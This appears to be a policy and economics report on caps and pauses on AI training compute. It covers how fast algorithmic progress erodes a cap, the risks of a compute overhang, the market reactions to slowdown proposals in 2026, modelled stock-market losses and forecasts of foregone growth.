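### How many ideas would a cap block?

Peter Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, tested that assumption against the historical record in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). He listed 36 innovations used in the initial training of two leading open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he estimated from the original paper how much computation the experiments took and how powerful the hardware was. He then counted how many would have been possible under various caps.

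About half of the innovations could still have been made under very strict limits, whether the limit capped total operations at the amount used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019, or capped hardware at eight H100s. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which a single H100 at 40% utilisation could do in little more than a day. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no computation, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, but some of these still needed many chips for a short time. The tests of ZeRO, a method for spreading a model across many processors, used hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

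Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The count may even overstate the caps' effect, since researchers short of compute would run smaller experiments, abandon failures sooner and look for ideas that need little compute to test.

The count may also understate the effect of caps. Published papers omit most failed experiments and often the later work that confirms an idea at full scale. The catalogue leaves out the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the refinement of models after initial training, which has since become much more important. Research is also using more computation, with the amount rising about 2.5-fold a year among innovations that needed a substantial amount. If that continues, the median innovation of 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. Barnett accepts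 that caps at those levels might slow progress.

The MIRI treaty's ceiling is the same size but applies to each training run, whereas the catalogue adds up all the experiments behind an innovation. A research team could stay under the treaty's ceiling by splitting its work into smaller runs, which helps explain why MIRI also wants to restrict research.

### How fast a fixed cap erodes

The time until better algorithms let a legal run match a given larger one is

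years = log(gap) ÷ log(yearly improvement)

where the gap is the ratio between the two runs, and the yearly improvement is the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls. For Grok 4 and the MIRI treaty, at the threefold rate its drafters cite, this gives log 500 ÷ log 3 ≈ 5.7 years. *The Closing Window* reports estimates of that yearly improvement from 3 to 60 times, so the answer could be much shorter.

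| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Cap at 10^24 FLOP (500-fold gap) | Cap at 10^25 FLOP (50-fold gap) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 5.7 years | 3.6 years |
| 6 times | 3.5 years | 2.2 years |
| 16 times | 2.2 years | 1.4 years |
| 60 times | 1.5 years | 1.0 year |

Making the cap ten times stricter adds only about two years of delay at the slowest rate and six months at the fastest. The yearly rate matters more than the cap's strictness, and nobody knows it well. Whitfill's model implies about 3.5 times a year, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 2 to 37. The 500-fold gap would close in about nine years at the low end of that interval and in less than two at the high end.

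All these figures assume that the cap doesn't affect algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that. An earlier study estimated that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team removed individual improvements from a small transformer and measured how much extra compute it needed to reach the same performance. The improvements they tested made training less than ten times more efficient, and the total stayed below 100 times even when they added others from published studies.

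Much of the missing gain seems to appear only in large runs. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs, the design that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to 2023 compute budgets, they attribute 88% of the efficiency gains they could account for (measured on a logarithmic scale) to two changes: the switch to transformers and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data. They conclude that limits on compute might substantially slow algorithmic progress, because developers would not get the full benefit of new methods and could not easily tell which ones work best at scale.

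This fits with Barnett's catalogue better than it first appears. Researchers needed only eight graphics chips to invent the transformer, but its largest benefits came only after companies trained much bigger models. A cap may therefore block few discoveries but still reduce the benefits of the ones researchers make.

The extrapolation is very long, though. The study's largest transformer had 29 million parameters, while the largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion, and the study stops in 2023. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would also allow about 77 times the 2023 compute budget used in the extrapolation, so developers would keep the large-scale gains already found and lose only those that need still larger runs.

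*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) works through an extreme version in which better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to exploit them. Capability equals algorithm quality A times training compute T until A reaches T, and then stays at T². In this model, a fixed cap on compute would eventually end progress, however much researchers improved their algorithms. But the paper also gives another possible explanation for Gundlach's result, which is that researchers developed methods that favour large runs because they expected ever more compute. Under a cap, they would have a strong reason to look for methods that favour small runs. A direct test would compare algorithmic gains at very different training budgets, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) leaves to future work.

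The rates in the table therefore probably overstate how quickly a strict cap would lose its effect, though nobody can yet tell by how much. A government could offset the remaining loss by lowering the cap each year, as Aguirre proposes.

### When restraint stops being possible

*The Closing Window*, which Barnett wrote a year after his catalogue, lists erosion as one of fifteen ways governments could lose the power to restrain AI. The paper uses a regime modelled on the MIRI treaty to examine whether governments could still restrain AI if they later decided to. It does not address whether they should do so now.

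Barnett mainly argues that governments must act before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model. He includes in this category models that could do great harm themselves and models that could help build or be turned into such a model. Once one exists, inspectors would have to find much smaller computers, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Deleting the model would not reassure a rival, because no one knows how to prove that every copy is gone. The largest open-weight models take up only about a terabyte, and ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines.

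The paper sorts the fifteen pathways into four groups and rates how easily governments could reverse each one.

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Owners defeat chip monitoring | Governments lose track of existing chips or of new production | – |
| Compute thresholds | – | Training spreads across small sites; research restrictions fail | Algorithms keep improving; a new approach needs far less compute |
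| Dangerous models | – | – | Someone develops one, releases it, or releases one that can survive without human help |
| Politics | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; nobody punishes violations | Society comes to depend on AI; power spreads beyond the US and China | – |

Several of these pathways reinforce one another. Governments that expect a ban might stockpile chips beforehand, and each hidden cluster becomes more useful as algorithms improve. Sixteen H100s, the most the MIRI treaty would allow outside monitored sites, can do about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. If algorithms improved threefold annually, a year of training on those chips could produce a model that matches Grok 4 after about seven years of improvement.

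Barnett recommends five steps that would fall short of a halt:

- Governments should locate existing chips, require tamper-resistant location tracking on new ones, and steer small users towards renting from the cloud.
- They should keep chip production concentrated, partly through export controls on manufacturing equipment.
- They should pay for or require monitoring technology that can tell training from inference and withstand attacks by a state.
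- Developers should have to report capabilities, incidents and hardware, with protection for whistleblowers and perhaps resident inspectors.
- The United States and China should start to exchange information about data centres and AI capabilities.

He says these steps would cost relatively little today but does not estimate how much. His ratings of reversibility are also judgements, and he concedes that nobody can say how many untracked chips would be too many. He therefore advises governments to act early. That advice is most persuasive for measures that are cheap and easy to undo, such as reporting rules. A permanent system for tracking chips is harder to justify on the same grounds, because critics fear the powers it would give the state.

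### Compute overhang

A limit can also end suddenly. If chips continue to accumulate during a pause, developers may be able to make up much of the lost progress when it ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines an overhang as how much leading laboratories could quickly improve their systems if allowed to, especially by using more training compute. *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay written when GPT-4 was the leading model, argued that a pause would make a sudden jump in capability more likely.

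*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model in which compute doubles every six months, whether or not developers are allowed to train. Without a pause, the leading country takes 18 months to get from automated coding to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. If it pauses for the first 36 months, it reaches that level in month 39.6. The 36-month pause delays the milestone by only 21.6 months because the work then takes 3.6 months instead of 18.

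The same growth makes an agreement harder to maintain. A country six months behind the leader would need 12 months to catch up if it started training in secret at the beginning of the pause, but only 5.7 months if it started two years in, so inspectors would have less time to find the breach. In Gan's example, the monitoring needed to deter cheating becomes too expensive for voluntary cooperation after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to nearly 32 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. Gan presents these numbers as illustrations, and the model's values for survival and strategic control are not based on evidence. But Plan A's pause would last five years, so its supporters need a reason to expect much cheaper or faster monitoring.

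Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates how much faster an intelligence explosion would be if Plan A collapsed. In the Plan A scenario, compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, and the AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes the explosion about five times faster. A collapse in 2033 would therefore make it 25 times faster, shortening a year-long process to two weeks. A collapse in 2040 would make it about 600 times faster, shortening the same process to less than a day. To guard against this, Plan A would let each side destroy the other's data centres if the other cheats. Forethought doubts that a government would detect the breach in time, or would agree to lose its own data centres in return.

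The main reply to the overhang argument is historical. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked through several hundred graphs of technological progress for a pause with an outside cause followed by rapid catch-up, and found no good example. The closest was land speed records, which barely advanced between 1939 and 1963, while World War II and its aftermath gave engineers the jet engine. The records then rose rapidly for two years without quite returning to the old trend.

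AI Impacts suggests several reasons: governments rarely lift a ban completely, investors and talented people leave a restricted field, and a ban reduces demand for the technology's main input. The last reason is weaker for a pause that permits inference, because companies would still need chips to serve their customers. The historical search was for bans that ended by policy, so it provides little evidence about an agreement that breaks down because one side cheats.

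The size of the overhang depends largely on whether the limit also holds down the stock of chips. Forethought leans towards stopping the construction of chip factories and data centres while letting algorithms advance slowly. It admits that algorithms leak to secret projects more easily than chips do, and that larger models with readable reasoning may be safer than smaller, more opaque ones. But if this choice proved wrong, governments could allow more chips later, whereas it would be much harder to persuade owners to destroy existing data centres.

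## What would it cost in the first few years?

Stopping the growth of the chip stock reduces the overhang, but it also makes a limit more expensive at the start. Data centres and the chips inside them are now among the largest investments in the American economy, and much other spending depends on them. Since no government has imposed a strict limit, estimates of the early cost have to come from national accounts, modelling, and how markets have reacted when a slowdown looked possible.

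### From cancelled orders to household budgets

Chip orders would fall first, because a developer barred from training a larger model has no reason to buy the chips for it. But developers would still need chips to serve their customers. The asset manager Invesco attributes the growth in demand for compute to better models and wider use. It expects use to keep widening even if frontier development slows, because existing models are useful and similar capabilities keep getting cheaper. Orders would therefore probably fall by less than training budgets.

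Data centre construction would slow after a delay, because a half-finished data centre earns nothing. Owners would have good reason to complete many of the projects under way and cancel later ones. Building contractors, electricity suppliers and makers of cooling and power equipment would all lose business.

Share prices would fall long before construction stopped, because they reflect the profits investors expect years ahead. Credit would tighten too. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta used to pay for data centres out of their own profits, but they increasingly borrow or sell shares, according to NDTV's *AI's Wobbly House Of Cards Puts Markets And US Economy At Risk*, a Bloomberg article from September 2026. It also reports almost $2.4 trillion in commitments for leases, energy and the like, most of it related to AI. Companies would still owe many of those payments even if the law kept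 the chips idle.

In *After the AI Crash* (2026), Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University explains how losses could spread if AI investment collapsed. Chipmakers and cloud companies own stakes in the developers that buy from them, so trouble at one company quickly reaches the others. Pension funds, life insurers and retirement accounts supply much of the private credit behind data centres. Lenders with heavy losses would also lend less to businesses unrelated to AI.

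The fall in share prices would reduce households' savings, and they would then cut their spending. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* reports that American consumption grew at an annual rate of 3.8% in the third quarter of 2026, although total wages had risen only 0.6% over the year after inflation. It concludes that richer households were probably spending their gains from shares. If those gains disappeared, restaurants and shops would lose customers, and some of their workers would lose their jobs.

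Cheaper inference would offset some of the cost, because chips no longer used to train models could run them instead. OpenAI used half of its compute for research in 2025. If a pause freed 90% of that half and all the freed compute went to customers, OpenAI's inference capacity would nearly double, from 50% of its total compute to 95%. Lower prices would benefit customers but reduce what chip owners earn from each chip.

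A slowdown would also free workers, chips and money for other uses. The National Memo reports that businesses in parts of the country cannot find construction workers, that investment in buildings other than data centres has fallen since the start of 2025, and that computer prices rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter after falling for decades. Shifting these resources would take time, though, and an electrician laid off in Texas might not live near the next job.

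### Gross investment and net growth

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the five largest cloud companies, plan about $700 billion of capital expenditure in 2026, according to Ramzanali. Tom's Hardware later reported that all but Oracle planned a combined $725 billion or so, 77% more than in 2025. The Bloomberg article says the same four are expected to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027.

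Economists disagree about how much of US growth this spending explains. Estimates for 2025 range from 92% of growth to "basically zero", the conclusion of Goldman Sachs economists, according to The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington*. Morningstar's *US Economic Outlook* (2026) puts the contribution at about 0.4 percentage points. According to Bloomberg Economics, AI investment accounts for half of the roughly 2% growth in the year to September 2026.

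Most of the disagreement concerns imports. Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the value of what a country produces, and statisticians calculate it as

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

When an American company installs a $40,000 chip made in Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $40,000, so the purchase itself adds nothing to US GDP. The Spokesman-Review cites estimates that computer gear makes up about three-quarters of the cost of an AI data centre. If all that gear were imported, a $10 billion data centre would add $10 billion to investment but only about $2.5 billion to GDP.

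FXStreet's *US GDP* gives figures from the bank TD Securities for the last quarter of 2025. AI investment added 0.7 percentage points to growth, but imports of computers and chips subtracted 1.3, a net effect of about −0.6. Timing probably explains part of the negative figure, since a chip may arrive in one quarter and count as business investment in a later one. The figure doesn't mean that the chips reduced American production. For 2025 as a whole, TD Securities puts the net contribution close to zero.

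The same pattern appeared on a larger scale in the third quarter of 2026. The US government's second estimate put growth at an annual rate of 4.3%, up from 3.4% in the first estimate. Fixed investment of all kinds added 2.10 percentage points to growth and net exports subtracted 3.21, according to Freedom Bunker's *Q3 GDP Revised Sharply Higher To 4.3%* (2026). Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) reported that, in the first estimate, investment in information processing equipment grew at a rate of 37.4%. Analysts cited in the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* calculate that imports of computers, chips and telecommunications equipment subtracted about 1.5 points.

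Growth figures are also a poor guide to what a halt would cost, because investment contributes to growth only while it is rising. If companies spent exactly as much next year as this year, the contribution would drop to zero even if no project were cancelled. The level of spending is a better guide to the direct loss. The $725 billion planned by the four companies equals about 2.3% of US GDP, which the Spokesman-Review puts at $31 trillion. A quarter of that spending is for things other than computer gear, and equals about 0.6% of GDP. If all the spending stopped, the direct loss of US output would probably lie between those two percentages, before any effect on share prices, credit or consumption. The upper figure is too high because some of the money goes on imports, foreign sites and projects unrelated to AI, and the lower one leaves out American-made equipment.

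Much of the remaining loss would fall on the countries that make the equipment, above all Taiwan and South Korea.

### McCluskey's model of a two-year pause

The most detailed estimate of the effect on markets comes from Peter McCluskey, an investor who supports some limits on AI. In May 2026 he published a model he had built partly to decide what to do with his shares and partly to predict how strongly people would oppose a pause. In his scenario, governments decide in late 2027 to treat AI as slightly more dangerous than nuclear weapons. An international agency then restricts large data centres for two years from the start of 2028.

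McCluskey assumes that spending on training falls by 90% and that AI capabilities improve at a fifth of their usual speed. Lower prices for compute encourage more inference, which offsets part of the loss. The rules also slow other high-performance computing by 15%, because regulators cannot always tell harmless work from the research they want to stop. Training resumes in 2030 under moderate regulation, and capabilities then improve at half the unregulated rate.

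In his central case, the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, falls 27.8% immediately and is still down 17.6% after a year.

| Group of companies | Value before the pause | Immediate change | Change after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | $8 trillion | −56.2% | −49.5% |
| Hyperscalers | $22 trillion | −34.1% | −23.8% |
| Frontier AI laboratories | $3 trillion | −68.9% | −63.9% |
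| AI applications | $4 trillion | −43.6% | −34.1% |
| Other S&P 500 companies | $35 trillion | −12.0% | −0.6% |
| Total | $72 trillion | −27.8% | −17.6% |

The immediate loss is about $20 trillion, including $4.2 trillion from companies outside AI. McCluskey expects investors to overreact briefly because they become more cautious and lenders force some of them to sell shares bought with borrowed money. A year later, companies outside AI have recovered almost completely, while chipmakers and AI laboratories have hardly recovered.

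He also varied his main assumptions one at a time. The next table gives the immediate fall at the mildest and most severe settings he tested. In his central case, the fall is 27.8% for the S&P 500 and 34.1% for hyperscalers.

| Assumption | Settings | S&P 500 | Hyperscalers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How central AI is to economic growth | Low to high | 22.5% to 31.8% | 26.8% to 40.4% |
| How much of AI's near-term value needs new frontier training | Low to high | 22.2% to 31.2% | 26.3% to 38.9% |
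| Progress allowed after the pause, as a share of the unregulated rate | 75% to 30% | 24.5% to 30.3% | 29.5% to 37.7% |
| Yearly growth in available compute without a pause | 40% to 80% | 24.1% to 30.8% | 29.0% to 38.4% |
| Length of the pause | 1 to 4 years | 27.5% to 29.6% | 33.7% to 36.7% |
| Number of easy tasks left for AI to take over | Low to high | 27.1% to 28.4% | 33.2% to 34.9% |

When he set the first two assumptions low together, the S&P 500 fell by 18.9%. With both high, it fell by 35.9%.

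The length of the pause makes little difference to shareholders, who lose only about two percentage points more from a four-year pause than from a one-year pause. The model's revenue forecast helps explain why. Without a pause, yearly AI revenue grows from $930 billion in 2027 to about $200 trillion in 2040, but with a two-year pause it reaches only $26 trillion. Less than 1% of the total difference arises during the pause. The rest comes later, because continued regulation keeps growth slower and because that growth starts from a smaller base. The model therefore mostly measures investors' fear of a permanently slower industry. A government that could credibly promise to lift the limit in full might cause a much smaller loss, although few supporters of a pause would want to make that promise.

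### Shares and the economy

The forecast for 2040 is hard to accept as a basis for pricing shares. It puts AI revenue at $200 trillion a year, more than six times the present GDP of the United States. The accompanying assumption is that, if there is no pause, economic growth would rise gradually to 30% a year by 2040, and none of the sensitivity tests changes that assumption directly. McCluskey describes the revenue figure as his guess at what investors will believe by 2028, more than as his own forecast. If investors never come to believe it, they have far less to lose from a pause.

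Another reason for caution is that the model gives the AI sector an "implied" loss of value of about $840 trillion, more than eleven times what the whole group of companies is worth before the pause. The headline fall of $20 trillion is much more plausible, but it doesn't follow directly from the revenue forecast. McCluskey himself says his specific numbers depend on "fairly arbitrary assumptions".

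He also assumes that share prices before the pause would not be inflated by a bubble. If they were, some of the loss would happen even without a pause. Torsten Slok, chief economist at Apollo Global Management, wrote in August 2026 that the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, could drop by as much as 50% if AI spending failed to pay off. Morningstar already projects that AI capital expenditure will slow in 2027. A limit imposed after such a fall would destroy much less wealth than one imposed at the peak, though people would probably still blame the limit for both losses.

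One reader objected that the analysis seems to equate the stock market with the economy. Investors who sell AI shares can buy others, and over time companies move their money and workers into the next-best projects. The model's figures support the distinction. In the model, AI revenue falls by only 2% in the first year of the pause, and most of what shareholders lose is a claim on future profits. Interest rates in 2029 are about 7% instead of 11%, which would help anyone with a mortgage or a business loan.

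Such a loss could still cause a recession. Suppose American households owned all the shares in the model and cut their yearly spending by three cents for every dollar they lost, a figure within the range economists commonly use. The 28% fall in share prices, a loss of $20 trillion, would then reduce spending by about $600 billion, or roughly 2% of current US GDP. The actual effect would be smaller if foreigners owned some of the shares or prices recovered, and larger if banks stopped lending.

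### The market reaction in September 2026

On Saturday 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower and more closely supervised development of frontier AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly supported the idea. The first trading day after the essay was Monday 14 September.

Investors sold AI shares around the world. Nvidia fell by 3.4% and a widely followed index of chipmakers lost 5.9%, according to *Wall Street ends down, calls for AI slowdown pummel chipmakers* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Standard. The Associated Press gave the same figure for Nvidia. South Korea's main index fell by 3.3%. SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, lost 10.7% in Tokyo, but its shareholders had a separate reason to sell, because Altman had also said that OpenAI would probably not go public until 2027. The losses spread to the electricity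 sector, where GE Vernova, which makes power equipment, was down 8%, according to *AI Stocks Drop On Calls For A Global Slowdown* (2026), an Associated Press story from that morning carried by ETV Bharat.

The wider market barely moved. The S&P 500 lost about 0.5%, and more of its companies rose than fell. Several software companies that investors had expected AI to hurt gained between 4% and 7.4%. The Nasdaq composite, a broad index with many technology companies, regained more than half of its early loss by the close, according to the Associated Press report *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (Choe, 2026). It set a record in October, according to NDTV Profit's *Three Reasons Why US Stock Market Is Crashing*, so it had recovered completely within about seven weeks.

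The episode is weak evidence of what a real limit would do, because investors were reacting to an essay. President Trump and the Chinese government both rejected the proposal within days. Invesco expected any pause to be temporary, perhaps only weeks, and saw no sign that Anthropic had changed its investment plans, which included nearly $520 billion in infrastructure commitments. Oil prices also rose that day, and the interest rate on ten-year US government debt briefly passed 5%, so nobody can say how much of the fall the essay caused.

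A small fall in share prices proves little. If McCluskey's estimate of 27.8% is right, a fall of 0.48% in the S&P 500 could mean only that investors had raised their estimate of the chance of such a pause by roughly 1.7 percentage points. The fall in chip shares would imply a rise of about 10 points. The mismatch might mean that McCluskey overestimates the damage to companies outside AI, since most of them gained that day. But the mere possibility of a pause doesn't force investors to repay loans or push contractors into bankruptcy, so the wider damage he describes had little chance to appear.

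### When the companies paused themselves

The two largest independent developers have also interrupted some of their work. For two weeks in August 2026, OpenAI stopped the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed at the end of August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

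OpenAI's revenue appears to have kept growing. The Business Times reported on 13 August that it was running at more than $40 billion a year, and in late September Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion. The reports may not count revenue in the same way, so the size of the increase is uncertain. Reuters put Anthropic's annual rate at more than $65 billion at the end of July, but that was before the company disclosed its pause, so the figure doesn't cover what happened afterwards.

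Two weeks without some training was unlikely to reduce sales, because customers pay for models that already exist, and those stayed on sale. On 3 September, days after the pause, OpenAI also began to release GPT-6 Astra, which it had trained before the pause, and customers were soon buying it. The lasting cost of a pause would come when a model that should have been released is not, and rivals under no limit might then take some of the customers. Both companies also kept buying compute, so their suppliers were unaffected.

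A longer test began in late September, when OpenAI stopped more of its training and shelved its next model. By early December, investors were worried about the company's revenue targets, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026). Their worry could stem from momentum lost to the pause, competition, or disappointing demand.

### Stopping training or stopping construction

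If only training were paused, companies could keep building data centres for inference as long as customers wanted more of it, and the price of inference would probably fall. A halt to all data-centre building would hold capacity fixed while demand grew, so the price would probably rise unless efficiency improved quickly enough to make up for the missing chips.

On 5 November 2026, two days after midterm elections in which Democrats won control of Congress, the Nasdaq fell more than 5% and over $2 trillion of market value disappeared, according to KJZZ's *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (2026), an NPR report. Several Democratic candidates had promised to resist new data centres, and Gina Hinojosa, who won the race for governor of Texas, had campaigned on a pause in construction there. The bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put about 30% of the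 US data-centre capacity due in 2028 at risk.

Companies that build data centers lost most on the first day. finanzen.at's *The AI Selloff Is Getting Worse* reports that shares in some builders and power-equipment suppliers fell by 20% or more on 4 November, while the S&P 500 rose. CNA's *AI, data-center stocks slump as Democratic sweep clouds expansion plans* reports that the hyperscalers held up because investors thought slower construction might restrain their spending. The next day Amazon and Alphabet also fell, by 3.3% and 1.5% during trading. CoreWeave, a "neocloud" (a company that rents out AI chips and depends on rapid expansion), fell by 11%. Companies that already own a lot of compute might benefit from a halt, since they could charge more for it.

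| | Pause on frontier training | Halt to new data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Chip orders | Fall, but demand for inference continues | Fall to replacements once existing sites are full |
| Construction | Continues where inference pays for it | Stops after current projects |
| Price of inference | Probably falls | Probably rises as demand grows |
| Most exposed companies | Frontier laboratories, chipmakers | Builders, equipment suppliers, neoclouds |
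| Market episode | 14 September: Nasdaq −0.6%, chip index −5.9% | 5 November: Nasdaq down more than 5%, chip index −8% during the day |

The November fall was much larger, but investors probably also thought that state governments were more likely to block data centres than the federal government was to stop training. The election raised the prospect of other AI regulation too. So the comparison does not show that a building halt costs nine times as much, though the pattern of winners and losers is what one would expect.

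Later events made it even harder to tell why shares were falling. By 25 November the Nasdaq had briefly fallen 20% below its record. *Nasdaq sinks about 4 percent*, a market report from that day, lists fears of regulation alongside new tariffs and doubts about debt-funded spending. An analyst quoted in The Irish Times' *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks* (2026) mainly blamed higher interest rates. Nvidia had also removed its chief executive and then reinstated him. On 4 December AI shares dropped again while most other US shares rose, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia and other AI stocks drag down Wall Street* (2026). Figures released that day showed that American employers had cut a net 6,000 jobs in November, while economists had expected a gain of 90,000. It is too early to say whether the fall in AI shares contributed to the job losses.

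### Who would bear the loss?

Shareholders would lose the most money. Many of them are rich, but ordinary savers also own shares in AI companies through pension funds and retirement accounts. Ramzanali writes that after the dot-com crash of 2000, seven in ten American 401(k) retirement accounts lost at least a fifth of their value, and 200,000 people in Silicon Valley lost their jobs. He cites a warning that an AI crash on the same scale could cost American households more than $20 trillion.

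Workers would lose less money in total than investors but could suffer more. A construction worker who loses a job may also lose health insurance, while a diversified investor can wait for prices to recover. But the limit would help businesses that AI has priced out of the market for chips, builders or loans, and workers whose jobs better AI would have replaced. These gains would be small and widely spread, and most recipients might never connect them with the limit.

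Compensation could make the loss fairer and weaken the opposition, but at a high price. A government that bought back a single year's equipment at cost would spend roughly $540 billion, three-quarters of the $725 billion that four companies planned to invest in 2026. A compute reserve would instead compensate chipmakers by buying their chips, and the government could recover some of the money by leasing them out. No government could plausibly make up a $20 trillion fall in share prices. One participant in the discussion of Plan A, who favoured dismantling the chip supply chain, accepted that this would cause a huge stock market crash and that compensating the companies would be expensive.

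A state promise to refund companies' costs would also let them keep building until the deadline with little risk. The extra building would increase both the payout and the number of chips that inspectors must track. Paying only for equipment bought before a past date would avoid this problem, but would leave out companies that invested legally after that date.

Ramzanali opposes bailouts for AI companies, related technology firms and their lenders. If the government does provide relief, he wants the public to receive something of equal value, such as shares in the companies. He would spend public money on workers instead, through broader unemployment insurance and a "digital Works Progress Administration", named after the Depression-era agency that employed millions of Americans. He also wants Congress to turn abandoned data centres into a public cloud and limit the financial arrangements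 that could spread losses.

He designed these measures for a collapse caused by too much investment, and not all of them suit a deliberate limit. Unemployment insurance would help in both cases, and a public cloud could run existing models for schools, hospitals and scientists. But he also wants the government to sustain AI research that companies stop funding, which could undermine a pause unless the money funded work that the pause allowed. A government planning a limit, unlike one facing a crash, can choose the date. It could restrict risky borrowing and set up support for workers in advance, then phase the limit in, although each month of notice would give companies more time to stockpile chips.

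## How much long-run growth would be given up?

If a compute limit slows growth for several years, the economy may remain smaller than it would otherwise have been long after the limit ends, whereas share prices can recover within months. This lost output is the main long-run opportunity cost of a compute limit. It equals the gap between growth with and without new frontier models. The gap is smaller than the whole value of AI because most proposed limits would let people keep using existing models.

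If AI as a whole would add three percentage points to yearly growth, and existing models would supply one of them, the limit would lower yearly growth by two points while it lasted. Economists have published many estimates of AI's total effect but hardly any of the part that depends on new models, so the growth lost to a limit has to be inferred from studies of other questions.

### Why the forecasts differ so much

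The economist Tom Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists fourteen forecasts published between March 2023 and September 2025. The lowest adds 0.07 percentage points to yearly growth and the highest adds 30. (The highest is really a forecast of total growth, but at that scale the distinction hardly matters.)

The lowest estimate of AI's effect on growth comes from Daron Acemoglu of MIT. He assumes that AI can help with 20% of the tasks in the US economy, and that companies will find it profitable to use AI on 23% of those within ten years, which is 4.6% of all tasks. On each of these, AI saves 27% of the labour cost. Labour is a little over half of total cost, so he estimates that the economy's productivity would rise by about 0.71% over the decade, or 0.07% a year. Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high, because the early evidence comes from tasks that are easy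 for AI to learn.

Multiplying estimates together makes a forecast very sensitive to changes in them. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different published estimates into the same formula and got 0.68 percentage points a year, almost ten times as much. Economists at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, expect between 0.25 and 0.6 points for the United States. In 2023, Goldman Sachs forecast about 1.5 points, assuming widespread adoption.

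Some of the fourteen forecasts also draw on others. Researchers at the International Monetary Fund and the European Central Bank reused Acemoglu's method for Europe, and the Penn Wharton Budget Model uses his figure of 23%. The Bank for International Settlements assumes a gain of 1.5 points, partly because Goldman Sachs had forecast the same gain.

For a compute limit, the most important difference between the forecasts is the kind of AI they assume. Acemoglu's 20% comes from ratings published in 2023 of what language models could do. Those models already exist, so a ban on training better ones would leave most of his gain intact. Forecasts of double-digit growth assume AI that can do most human work. Nobody has built that yet, so a strict limit would postpone nearly all of the gain. The more growth people expect from AI, the larger the share of it they should expect to lose under a limit.

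### Anthropic's three scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) covers much of this range with one model. It was published by the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to a company with an obvious interest in the subject. In the model, AI's effect on productivity depends on how many tasks it can affect, how often people use it for those tasks, and how much it helps each time. The scenarios diverge after mid-2026, when AI affected an estimated 14% of tasks and people used it for about 10% of the work within them, or only 1.4% of all work.

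| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people use it | 35% | 57% | about 120% |
| GDP compared with a path without AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Yearly GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. The scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, so a pause that ended before then would give up little growth in any of them. The model may understate AI's effect because it leaves out robots and gives AI only a small role in speeding up research. It may also overstate the effect because it leaves out financial crises and the drop in spending by people who lose their jobs.

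In the extreme scenario, workers as a group earn only 0.5% more than they would have without AI, while income from capital is 81% higher. Most of the growth that a limit postpones would therefore have gone to people who own shares, buildings and machines, unless governments taxed and redistributed some of the capital income.

### GATE, a growth model that starts from chips

Epoch AI's model, which *GATE* (2025) describes in full, is especially relevant to a compute limit because everything in it begins with spending on computing. Its main equations form a loop:

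- Spending buys chips, and better algorithms multiply what those chips can do. The product is called "effective compute". Faster expansion costs disproportionately more, and about 30% of the stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year.
- Training compute determines which tasks AI can do. Above a threshold, every tenfold increase adds the same share of tasks, until AI can do them all.
- Inference compute determines how much of each task AI does. The number of "digital workers" on a task equals the inference compute devoted to it divided by the amount one such worker needs.
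- Output comes from human and digital work combined with capital and with fixed resources such as land. The tasks depend on one another, so those that only humans can do hold back the rest.
- Part of the output pays for more chips and more research, and the loop begins again.

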